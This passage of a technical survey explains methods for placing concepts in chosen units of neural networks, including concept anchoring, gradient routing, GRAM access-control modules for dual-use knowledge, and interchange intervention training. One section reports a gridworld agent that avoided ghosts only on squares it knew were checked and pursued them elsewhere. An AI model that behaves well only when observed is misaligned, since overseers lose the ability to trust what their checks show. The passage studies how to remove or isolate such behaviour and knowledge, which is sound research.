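| Subspace, axes 1 and 2 | Sum of ẑᵢ² over all other axes | Labelled examples | 0 | 0 |
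| Anti-subspace, axis 1 | Sum of ẑᵢ² over the reserved axis | All examples | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Anti-anchor, direction −v | max(0, −ẑ·v) | All examples | 0 | 0.6 |

The anchor term suits a concept that one direction can represent. The subspace term suits a concept such as hue, which is circular and needs at least two axes. The last two terms keep other colours away from a reserved place.

The labels were deliberately sparse and noisy. Each time pure red came up in training, it had an 8 percent chance of being labelled "red". For an orange with full red and half green, the chance was about 0.8 percent. Each model received about 83 red labels among 96,064 training examples, or 0.09 percent.

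The task was easier than that percentage suggests, because the examples were repeated draws from a grid of only 512 colours. Each colour came up about 188 times, and pure red received a label about 15 times, whereas a language model is rarely trained on the same passage that often.

### Suppressing red and deleting it

Fraser and Wielopolski removed red in two ways. Suppression changes the activations while the model runs, by subtracting the part that points along v:

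ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ·v)v

For pure red, this leaves almost nothing. If the decoder then outputs middle grey, with all three channels at 0.5, the mean squared error is 0.25. In the paper's model, the error for red rose from 0 to 0.284, while lime, purple, black, grey and white were unaffected.

Ablation permanently sets to zero the encoder weights that write to axis 1 and the decoder weights that read from it. The encoder's output still goes through the normalisation step. Suppose the encoder produces (3, 0.1, −0.05, 0.02) for red. Ablation changes this to (0, 0.1, −0.05, 0.02), and normalisation then scales it up to about (0, 0.88, −0.44, 0.18). Values that previously had almost no effect now determine the output colour. A random colour would give an expected error of one third.

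In the first models, which had an anchor for red but no repulsion, ablating axis 1 damaged cyan as much as red. The anchor term had put red at the positive end of the axis, and nothing had kept cyan, its opposite, from ending up at the negative end, so zeroing the axis removed both.

Suppression spared cyan in the same model, even though cyan shared red's axis. The formula above would have removed cyan's negative component too. Fraser and Wielopolski also describe a version whose strength depends on how far a vector points towards v and falls to zero for vectors that point away. The results must come from a one-sided version of this kind, which left cyan intact because cyan points away from v.

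To make ablation selective, they added both repulsion terms. The anti-subspace term penalises any use of axis 1, whatever the colour, and the anti-anchor term adds a further penalty at the negative end. These terms apply to red too, so their timing matters. Repulsion was strong early in training to clear the axis. The anchor term became dominant around step 200 of 1,500, and the anti-subspace term fell almost to zero at step 750. They found no fixed weights that worked well.

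| Increase in error | Red | Cyan |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor only, suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Anchor only, ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Anchor and repulsion, suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Anchor and repulsion, ablation | 0.34 | 0.00 |

The unrounded error for red after the last ablation was 0.343.

The two models differed in size as well as in repulsion. According to the project notebook *Experiment 2.9*, an earlier attempt only added an anti-anchor term. This kept colours away from the opposite direction, but ablation then removed far more than red. The next design also had a fifth unit in the middle layer and more layers in the encoder and decoder. Reserving an axis for one concept leaves less room for everything else, and the original network may have been too small for that.

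Ablation also worked on a concept with two axes. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to axes 1 and 2 and ablated both. The error rose by between 0.16 and 0.33 for the four vivid colours they list and stayed at zero for black, grey and white.

### How typical the displayed models are

For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 autoencoders from different random starts and displayed one. They kept the models that no other run beat on all three of reconstruction, organisation of the layer and selectivity, then chose the most selective of these. Selectivity is the R² between each colour's error after the intervention and its similarity to red, so a high value means that the intervention predictably damages mainly reddish colours.

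| Intervention | Displayed model | Average of 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression, anchor only | 0.99 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| Ablation, with repulsion | 0.98 | 0.86 ± 0.15 |

Suppression gives similar results in nearly every run, but the results of ablation vary much more between runs. Someone who trains 60 small models can choose one where ablation works well, but a developer usually trains a large model only once and has to accept the result.

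The ablation scores are also somewhat generous, because Fraser and Wielopolski chose the cube of similarity after seeing that it fitted well, and then offered an explanation for it. For suppression, they predicted before fitting that error should grow with the square of similarity, because removing a component changes a vector in proportion to the component's size.

Fraser and Wielopolski attribute the varying results of ablation to the normalisation step, which unreliably redistributes what is left after the deletion. In *Concept control in transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring*, a Manifund funding page with progress reports, Fraser writes that choosing a specific replacement for the deleted concept solves the problem, because the small leftover values then no longer determine where red goes.

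Ablation may also leave traces. In the example above, ablation shortens red's vector from about 3 to 0.11, measured before normalisation. An attacker who can see inside the encoder could look for unusually short vectors to find which inputs the deleted concept covered. Fraser and Wielopolski raise this possibility but did not test whether it would help anyone restore the concept.

Each penalty takes little compute, but training took longer than such a simple model would otherwise need, according to *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary of the work. In the model with repulsion, the schedule for the concept terms had ten hand-set points, each giving a weight at a particular step. According to the summary, the extra training time and the work of setting schedules by hand should both be manageable in larger models, where anchored concepts would be a smaller part of the whole,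 but nobody has measured how either grows when many concepts have anchors.

### Anchoring red in a transformer

Fraser's successor project, *SCA2* (published on GitHub under the username z0u), investigates whether the method also works in transformers. The plan in the repository is to place a colour in the residual stream first, then place an operation such as addition and try suppressing it. A later stage would test whether a model can lose the ability to produce an answer but still recognise it.

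The results so far are on Manifund. The model is a small transformer with normalised activations. It completes equations such as "red + blue = purple", using 216 colours. Each label applies to a whole equation and shows only that red occurs somewhere in it. These labels imitate those available for real text, where someone might know that a passage is about chemistry but not which tokens express the concept.

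With only the anchor term, red moved to its assigned direction, but the other colours moved with it. Adding an anti-subspace term helped, especially when Fraser kept it strong for longer. Restricting the anchor to the first colour in the equation worked even better, but this requires knowing which token matters.

Fraser then replaced the average penalty over all tokens with a soft minimum, which gives most weight to the token closest to the anchor. Suppose the anchor penalties for three tokens are 0.9, 0.2 and 1.0. An average pulls on all three equally, while a soft minimum pulls mainly on the second. The soft minimum singled out the red token whether it came first or second in the equation, and worked about as well as supplying red's position during training. It needed careful tuning, because only the softest version kept less-red colours properly graded in every run.

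Fraser could hold the anchor term constant instead of scheduling it, and halve the length of training. The anti-subspace term still needed a schedule, because the grading was lost under a constant penalty with the same total strength.

Accuracy on the equations was essentially unchanged, which is good evidence that a designer can choose where one concept goes in a small transformer without harming the model. But Fraser had not yet tested suppression or ablation, so it isn't known whether the model depends on the anchored direction. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* notes that information in a transformer can bypass an intervention by routes that an autoencoder lacks. If someone removes red at one token, a later layer may still recover it from another token through attention.

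According to Manifund, the main attraction of the method is that one can bound its side effects from the geometry before intervening. The autoencoder results support only part of this claim. Geometry gives the exact distance that suppression moves each activation vector. Predicting the change in the output also requires knowing how the rest of the network responds to that movement and which inputs have a component along the axis. Fraser and Wielopolski had to measure which inputs have this component, and they describe the answer as an empirical result of training. The figures of 0.25 and one third, which the paper calls limits on the damage, are the errors expected from grey and random outputs. Larger errors are possible, since decoding red as cyan would give an error of 1.

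### Prescribing every axis at once

Anchoring fixes one or two axes and leaves the rest free. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Mark Oskin instead prescribed all 768 axes of the residual stream in part of a 12-layer language model with 125 million parameters.

Oskin first found that ordinary training does not determine how a model orients its internal concepts. In these models, the early and middle layers mostly use directions at about right angles to those the last weight matrix uses to predict the next token. Oskin aligned the output directions of two models trained from different random seeds and found that the orientations of their internal concepts differed by an average of 89.7 degrees. Random orientations give 91.4 degrees, while repeated measurements within one model differ by about 20 degrees. This agrees with McCann's finding that separately trained transformers differ by a nearly random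 rotation, and it suggests that a designer could choose the orientation without making the task harder.

For each training run, Oskin drew a random set of 768 perpendicular axes, B, and added a loss to each of the first six layers. If x̃ is the normalised activation vector that a layer reads, then Bᵀx̃ is the same vector measured along the new axes. The loss starts from a matrix of average products:

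M = average of (Bᵀx̃)(Bᵀx̃)ᵀ

The entry in row i and column j shows how strongly coordinates i and j vary together. The next step divides each entry by the typical sizes of its two coordinates, so that every diagonal entry becomes 1. The loss is the sum of the squares of all the other entries:

P = DMD, where D = diag(M)^(−1/2)

loss = Σ Pᵢⱼ² over all i ≠ j, added up over the six layers

It is zero when no two coordinates vary together.

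Oskin's loss rescales each coordinate before measuring the off-diagonal energy (the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of M), so a model can't lower the loss by making one coordinate huge. A model could do that if the loss were simply the off-diagonal energy divided by the energy of the whole matrix. Suppose two coordinates have diagonal entries of 1 and an off-diagonal entry of 0.8. The off-diagonal energy is 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 and the total is 3.28, so the ratio is 0.39. Adding an unrelated third coordinate with a diagonal entry of 100 lowers the ratio to about 0.0001, although the first two coordinates are as entangled as before. Oskin's loss stays at 1.28.

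The loss also has to apply to each layer separately, because when Oskin's loss pools the layers, a model can satisfy it by aligning only the one or two that are easiest to align.

The prescription added a new loss to a model that already had unusual constraints. One penalty kept the first six layers at right angles to the output directions and pushed the last six towards them. A fixed rotation between the two halves made this easier to train. With the new loss, seven of eight seeds produced a usable model. Without it, seven of eight runs had succeeded with one type of fixed rotation and nine of nine with another. The new loss therefore doesn't seem to make training much less reliable, although there were too few runs to detect a small effect.

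In the seven successful models, off-diagonal energy was 3 to 28 times lower along the prescribed axes than along other random axes. The difference appeared in all six layers. To check for the failure described above, Oskin removed the five strongest directions from the activations, and off-diagonal energy was still about four times lower along the prescribed axes. The difference was clearest in the normalised vectors that the layers take as input. In the raw residual stream, it was strongest in the first three layers.

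Performance changed little. Perplexity rose from 19.1 to 19.5, or about 2 percent. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 0.265, compared with 0.266 for ordinary training. The score on BLiMP, a grammar test, was 0.796, while the paper reports a range of 0.800 to 0.808 for the ordinary models. This may be a slight loss, although Oskin describes the score as within that range.

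The loss fixes a set of axes but does not assign named concepts to them, because it uses no concept labels. Making M diagonal aligns the prescribed axes with the principal directions of the activations, the uncorrelated directions along which they vary. "Legal text" or any other nameable property need not lie along one of these directions. The loss also stays the same if two axes swap places or one changes sign, so it cannot determine what goes on axis 17.

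Oskin suggests that models trained with the same prescribed basis would be directly comparable, without fitting a rotation between them. The experiment didn't test this, because each run had its own random basis. Even with a shared basis, two models could put the same information on different axes, and somebody would still have to match the axes. Putting a chosen concept on a chosen axis would also require labelled examples, such as those in Sparse Concept Anchoring.

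## Routing gradients so that chosen units learn chosen data

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the labels to decide which parts of the network learn from each example. Unlike anchoring penalties, it does not change the loss. If only one unit can learn from text about California, what the network learns from that text should end up in that unit. Later versions reserve blocks of units for whole domains, such as virology, so that a developer can remove the knowledge by deleting the block.

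### One update on two units

A network learns from an example in two passes. The forward pass computes the output and the loss. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each activation or weight changed slightly, and training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its original form, gradient routing changes only the backward pass. It replaces a layer's activation vector h with

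h̃ = m ⊙ h + (1 − m) ⊙ sg(h)

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and m is a mask that depends on the example's label. The stop-gradient operation, sg, returns h unchanged but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. The two terms add up to h, so the output stays the same. On the way back, the formula multiplies each unit's gradient by its mask value. A value of 1 lets the unit learn as usual, 0 stops it, and a negative value pushes it the opposite way.

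Suppose an input of 1 feeds two units through weights of 0.5 each, and the output adds up the two activations with weights of 1. The output is 1 but should be 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is −1 for each unit. With a step size of 0.1, one update gives:

| | No mask | Mask (1, 0), routing the example to unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the two units | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
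| Incoming weights after the step | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5 |
| Outgoing weights after the step | 1.05, 1.05 | 1.05, 1.05 |
| New output | 1.26 | 1.155 |
| New output with unit 1 deleted | 0.63 | 0.525 |

The mask keeps unit 2's incoming weight at 0.5. Its outgoing weight still grows, because the gradient reaches that weight before it reaches the mask. Deleting unit 1 therefore leaves an output of 0.525 instead of the original 0.5, so a little of what the network learned from the example is stored outside unit 1.

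### Splitting digits and placing California

Cloud and colleagues tried the method on an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5–9 to the last 16. They also penalised large values in the 32 numbers and correlations between the two halves. To check the split, they trained an extra decoder to rebuild every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. If the split is clean, this decoder should fail on 0–4 and succeed on 5–9.

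| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Neither, trained only on digits 5–9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Routing and penalties together split the digits, but neither did so alone. Routing may not be enough because, as the last row shows, an autoencoder that has never seen the digits 0–4 can still encode them well. Controlling which examples a unit learns from therefore doesn't fully control what it can represent. The same approach split the channels of an image classifier between two sets of 50 classes, but accuracy fell significantly, and a brief check suggested that the routing caused the drop.

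Each group of digits had 16 units, but Cloud and colleagues came closer to putting one concept on one axis in a 303-million-parameter language model that they steered towards California. Wherever the next token was "California", masks in layers 6 to 18 let gradients through only dimension 0 of the residual stream. All other tokens trained the whole stream, including dimension 0, so nothing explicitly kept other concepts off that axis.

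After training, they ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's output weights pointed along dimension 0. "California" came first, and "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida" were close behind, although the masks had applied only to "California". To steer the model, they subtracted 30 from dimension 0 after layer 10, because California happened to lie at the negative end. Four of the five steered samples in the paper mention California, and the fifth is about the nervous system. None of the five unsteered samples mentions California.

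A designer can therefore choose one axis of a language model and make it control a recognisable topic. But the topic is broader than California, since the axis also promotes other American states. The experiment tested steering but not ablation, so the model may also represent California elsewhere. Cloud and colleagues suspect that routing many concepts to their own units in this simple way would raise the training loss considerably.

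### Deleting what a region has learned

If all the knowledge of a topic is in known units, deleting those units should remove that knowledge. Unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge after training, often only suppress it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. The most reliable alternative is data filtering, which leaves the topic out of the training data, but this works only if someone can find all the relevant data.

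Cloud and colleagues tested a three-step method, Expand, Route, Ablate, on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove what the model learned from stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the data. They added 64 units to the feed-forward block of each of the first five layers and used masks to make words typical of these stories train mainly the new units. The mask was strongest for "tree" and weaker for words like "bird", which is about four times as common in tree stories as in others. After training, they deleted the new units and repaired the model with a few training steps on 64 other stories.

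When some of the tree stories were unlabeled, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability on tree stories than data filtering did, even after retraining on 64 tree stories. When all of them were labeled, the removal held up best against retraining with data filtering. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and routing more data increased the damage.

This damage was serious in a test on a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it initially harmed general ability more than virology. They then repaired the model by training it on ordinary text, and retrained it on two virology documents. The loss was then 0.18 above its starting point on virology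 and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the virology figure.

This suggests that the deletion affected more than the routed words. But the comparison is uneven, because the model had about 4,000 ordinary passages to help it recover and only two on virology.

### An agent with 1 percent of the labels

Routing can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to walk to the diamond and not to the ghost, but they could check which one it had reached only on some squares. The agent could see which squares these were. When trained with ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts on checked squares but walk to nearby ghosts on unchecked ones.

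The routed agent had two modules, one for diamonds and one for ghosts, and a gate that mixed their outputs. It received a reward for reaching either target. When the researchers could check which target the agent had reached, only the matching module learned from the episode, and the gate learned to select that module. In other episodes, the whole agent learned as usual. After training, the researchers fixed the gate so that only the diamond module acted.

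With a 1 percent chance that any given target could be checked, this agent outperformed both ordinary training and training only on checked episodes. With a 5 percent chance, it did about as well as those methods with 30 percent. It still walked onto a ghost that lay on the shortest path to the diamond, so deleting the ghost module had stopped it from pursuing ghosts but had not taught it to avoid them.

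The success also depends on the remaining module behaving sensibly on its own, which is easy in a small grid. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) continues this work in reinforcement learning.

### Absorption

A developer with labels for only some of the virology data could filter out the labelled part, but the model would still learn virology from the rest. Gradient routing can do better because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled examples train the chosen units to represent the topic. These units are also active on unlabelled examples of the same topic, where they reduce the prediction error and so leave the other units less to learn.

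The two-unit example shows how this could work. Suppose labelled examples have already raised unit 1's activation to 1.4, while unit 2's is still 0.5 and both outgoing weights are 1. An unlabelled example then gives an output of 1.9, so the error is 0.1 instead of 1. Both units learn because no mask is applied, but unit 2's incoming weight moves only a tenth as far as it did in the first update. In a filtered model, no unit has learned the topic from labelled examples, so the unlabelled ones initially have their full effect on the rest of the network.

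Absorption requires the chosen units to take part in the forward pass on unlabelled data. DEMix, an earlier method, gives each domain its own feed-forward block in every layer and runs only one of them at a time. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the block for tree stories, the model lost the topic only if every tree story had a label. This contrast with gradient routing supports their explanation, although the two methods also differ in other ways. The explanation also fits the states that joined California on dimension 0, but that result shows only that the effect spreads and doesn't establish how.

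### Masking weights instead of activations

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced selective gradient masking, which computes all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. A mask on activations lets unit 2's outgoing weight keep learning, as in the two-unit example, and stops earlier layers from receiving the gradient that would have passed through unit 2. With selective gradient masking, unit 2's outgoing weight in the example stays at 1, and deleting unit 1 leaves exactly 0.5.

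The method also changes the forward pass for some of the data:

| Data | Reserved units in the forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic to remove | Active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other data | Set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Active | All weights |

The middle row trains the model to work without the reserved units, which reduces the general damage when someone deletes them.

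Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer. Their method removed more Spanish than either filtering or the original gradient routing at every rate of missing labels they tested. It harmed English less than the original gradient routing, but more than filtering.

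To measure how much Spanish had reached the rest of the network, they asked how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to predict Spanish equally well. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two numbers, here 0.7 percent, leakage (a different quantity from leakage in concept bottlenecks). For filtering it is always 100 percent. With their method, leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but all of these models are very small.

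Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. In a model trained with complete labels, they turned off the masks and measured how strongly each kind of text would change each group of weights, relative to the weights' size. Spanish would mainly change the reserved weights, and English would mainly change the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that unlabelled text follows the division labelled text created. But English and Spanish would change the ordinary weights by similar amounts, which seems at odds with how little Spanish leaked. They suggest that the direction of these changes may matter as well as their size.

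A more realistic test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using an existing classifier's labels for whole articles. At any given level of general performance, the model had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data. Using the method was equivalent to wasting 5 or 6 percent of the training compute.

They then fine-tuned the models on biology until each predicted it as well as an unfiltered model:

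| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, a post-hoc method that scrambles the model's activations on the topic | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Routing therefore resists recovery about as well as never training on the articles. Its small lead over the first filter may arise partly because the routed model is slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training a filtered model early, so that its general loss matched the routed model's, the two recovered similarly in the later stages.

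### GRAM and its modules

In these models, a topic could only be kept or removed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduced GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method meant to let one model give different users access to different knowledge. For example, only a vetted biosecurity laboratory might get access to virology. The team developed GRAM at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

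GRAM adds a small module to every feed-forward block for each restricted domain. If E₁ is the ordinary block, or core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules, the layer computes

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. On virology text, the core and the virology module both help to predict the next token. The module always learns from the result, but the core and the other shared weights learn only some of the time. On ordinary text the core always learns, and sometimes a randomly chosen module runs and learns alongside it. All other modules stay off. To withhold virology from a user, the operator turns off its module.

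Roland and colleagues expressed performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means the model predicts some text as well as an ordinary model did after 80 percent of its training. They compared GRAM with filtering, MaxEnt, which is applied after training, and LoRA, which adds small matrices to existing weights. For LoRA, they trained a model on ordinary data, froze it, and then trained a separate set of matrices, called an adapter, for each domain.

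The smallest experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories, with four of 48 topics in modules. To test whether removed topics were really gone, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 128 passages from each removed topic. The average compute ratios were:

| Method | Ordinary topics | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
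| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering in every column, although filtering took five separate training runs. LoRA removed more but was clearly worse on ordinary topics. Fine-tuning almost completely undid MaxEnt's removal. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because most words in a story about aliens are ordinary. A ratio well above zero therefore doesn't mean removal has failed.

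Two settings control the separation. The first is how often domain text updates the core. Changing this from never to always raised the ratio for retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. The second is how often a module runs on ordinary text. If modules never run on it, turning one on harms ordinary topics. If one always runs, the core comes to depend on the modules, and its ratio falls to 0.79 when they are all off. Intermediate values avoid both problems.

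### GRAM on dual-use knowledge

The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for a company's private code) each added about 40 million tokens, and each had its own module. GRAM and LoRA both gave roughly the same results as filtering on ordinary, retained and removed data, with a fifth of the total training compute that filtering used.

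An attacker who fine-tuned on about half a million tokens from a removed domain recovered little more of it from GRAM or LoRA than from a filtered model, but mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal. So GRAM had no clear advantage over LoRA with full labels and one module at a time.

GRAM modules combined better than LoRA adapters. With all four GRAM modules on, the model performed as well on virology as it did with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on. Combining four LoRA adapters made performance worse in every domain. Because each GRAM module can be turned on or off independently, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

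GRAM also did better than filtering and LoRA when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues tested this in 400-million-parameter models by removing the labels from half of the data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as ordinary text, while GRAM ran and updated every part of the network on it.

| Method, half of the data labelled | Ordinary data | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
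| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 or below | 0.85 |

GRAM's lower ratio for removed domains is expected if absorption occurs, since each module was active on the unlabelled text from its domain. However, the missing labels were chosen at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as virology in an unusual style, which a module may absorb less well. Roland and colleagues also had to shrink the modules to an eighth of their usual size to get good results.

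### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion and keeping only virology among the restricted domains. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at all seven sizes. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed domains and recovered less after fine-tuning.

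The greater resistance to fine-tuning is partly a result of how the test was set up. The attacker always had about half a million tokens, roughly a fifth of a domain's training data at 50 million parameters but only 0.2 percent at 5 billion. The ratios are also relative, and the larger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out in their summary of the work. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

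Roland and colleagues trace GRAM's unexpectedly high result for virology at 5 billion parameters to a change in how they trained it. Large batches have to go through the network in pieces, and in most of the smaller GRAM models, gradients from ordinary text got mixed into the modules' updates. To compensate, they showed these models the domain data three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they prevented the mixing but kept the extra data. In a single run at 200 million parameters, without extra data, preventing the mixing raised the ratio for retained virology from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the removed domains almost unchanged. Routing therefore depends on keeping the gradients separate during training as well as on choosing the right masks.

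### Domains instead of single concepts

GRAM places knowledge much more coarsely than the California experiment did. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has 640 units in each of 24 layers, or 15,360 in total, and the method doesn't determine what any one of them represents. An operator can turn off the virology module, or weaken it by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1, but can't find "viral RNA" on a known axis.

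The modules also don't work as detectors in the way a concept unit does. The operator decides whether a module runs, so a running module doesn't show that a text is about virology. Cloud and colleagues suggested monitoring how strongly a routed region activates, but the GRAM experiments measured only the effects of turning modules on, off or down.

All the GRAM results measure how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out dangerous tasks. Removal also can't stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this weakness with filtering. When a harmful skill relies on the same knowledge as a useful one, no choice of module can separate them completely.

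Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models, and nobody has yet shown how to instruction-tune a GRAM model. Roland and colleagues list this as an open problem, since instruction tuning could strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.

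## Interchange intervention training

Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, specifies what a unit computes and how later layers use the result, whereas gradient routing controls only which examples the unit learns from. The designer writes down the steps of a calculation and assigns each intermediate result to chosen units. Training then continues until copying those units' values from one input's run into another's changes the network's output as the same swap would change the result of the written calculation.

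### Swapping a sum between two inputs

Suppose a network has to compute (a + b) + c. The designer writes a causal model of the task, a small program that defines which variable depends on which. This one has one intermediate variable, S = a + b, and outputs S + c. The designer then assigns S to unit 1 of a middle layer.

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, but sets a unit, here unit 1, to the value it had on another input, the source. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, S = a + b is 3 on the base, where the output is 6, and 9 on the source. Running the model on the base with S set to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. If unit 1 carries a + b and the network uses it, the intervention must also change the network's output from 6 to 12.

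A network can produce the correct output for every input and still fail this test. Suppose unit 1 holds a, unit 2 holds b + c, and the output adds them. After the swap, unit 1 holds 4 and unit 2 still holds 5, so the output is 9.

The counterfactual loss penalises this error. Write C(base, source) for the causal model's output on the base when S has its value from the source, and N(base, source) for the network's output after the matching swap of units. Then

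L_swap = Σ Loss(C(base, source), N(base, source)), over pairs of inputs

The causal model computes the correct answer for each swap, so nobody has to label the pairs by hand. The full objective adds the ordinary task loss and, if there are several variables, a swap loss for each:

L = L_task + λ Σ L_swap(V), over the variables V

The task loss has to stay because training on the interchange loss alone can change the network's ordinary output, as one update on the example shows. Suppose the interchange loss is half the squared error, the step size is 0.01, and the outgoing weights stay at 1. Unit 1's value came from the source, so its weights on (a, b, c) change in proportion to (4, 5, 6), from (1, 0, 0) to (1.12, 0.15, 0.18). Unit 2's value came from the base, so its weights change in proportion to (1, 2, 3), from (0, 1, 1) to (0.03, 1.06, 1.09). The output after the swap rises from 9 to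 11.73, close to the target of 12, but the ordinary output on (1, 2, 3) rises from 6 to 7.38.

Unit 1 has also gained some weight on c, which should be zero. Training on a single pair can't correct this, but training on other pairs can. With the outgoing weights fixed, the swap loss is zero on every pair only if unit 1 computes exactly a + b and unit 2 computes exactly c.

In deeper networks, the weights below the swapped units take part in both runs and receive a gradient from each.

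### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. They compared it with standard training and with multi-task training, which trains a linear classifier to predict each variable from its assigned units, much as a concept bottleneck trains units on labels. On two of the tasks they also tried data augmentation, which swaps parts of the inputs instead of values inside the network.

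In the first task, MNIST-PVR, an image contains four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit is a pointer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if it is 4 to 6, the bottom-left; and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right. The causal model has a variable for each digit, which Geiger and colleagues assigned to the matching quarter of an early layer in an 18-layer image network. They left certain digits out of certain positions during training; for example, the top-right digit was never 1, 2 or 3.

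| Training | Test accuracy | Test accuracy after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention and multi-task | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange intervention, same-position swaps only | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The method failed unless it also swapped values between positions, such as from the top left to the top right (last row). These swaps probably help because they expose the later layers to a 2 in the top-right position, which never occurs in the training images. Data augmentation supplies the same missing cases by moving the images themselves, so it is a fairer baseline than standard training. The method outperformed augmentation by 3 percentage points.

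In the second task, ReaSCAN, a network reads a command and a grid of objects and writes a list of actions that takes an agent to the right object. Geiger and colleagues assigned the object's size, colour and shape to 25 units each, and its vertical and horizontal distances from the agent to 50 units each. The tests used combinations that were missing from training, such as yellow squares, or targets in a new direction. The scores are the percentages of action lists that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs:

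| Training | New colour combination | New size combination | New direction | Longer action list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Multi-task | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Interchange intervention | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

The combination did best on all four tests, but it still failed most of the time on new directions and longer lists.

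The third task, MQNLI, is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The causal model's variable is the relation between the sentences' verb phrases. Geiger and colleagues assigned it to the vector above the first sentence's verb in BERT, a 12-layer language model. At layer 6 or later, the network's accuracy was nearly 100 percent both on ordinary questions and after swaps. An earlier BERT model trained without swaps had answered about 90 percent of the ordinary questions correctly. Data augmentation also produced near-perfect answers to these questions, but its accuracy after swaps was very low. Of the three tasks, MQNLI gives the clearest evidence that training on swaps changes how a network reaches its answers, even when another method produces equally good ones.

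The designer could put the variables only in certain places. In the image network, assigning them to layers closer to the output didn't work, and each quarter of the layer had to be directly above its own digit. In ReaSCAN, the choice of units also substantially affected performance.

### What zero loss proves

A causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if swapping a variable in the model always has the same effect on the answer as swapping the assigned units in the network. Geiger and colleagues prove that zero swap loss on all pairs of inputs guarantees this. The loss is a sum of terms that can't be negative, so if it is zero, every term is zero, and a term is zero only if the model's and the network's answers match.

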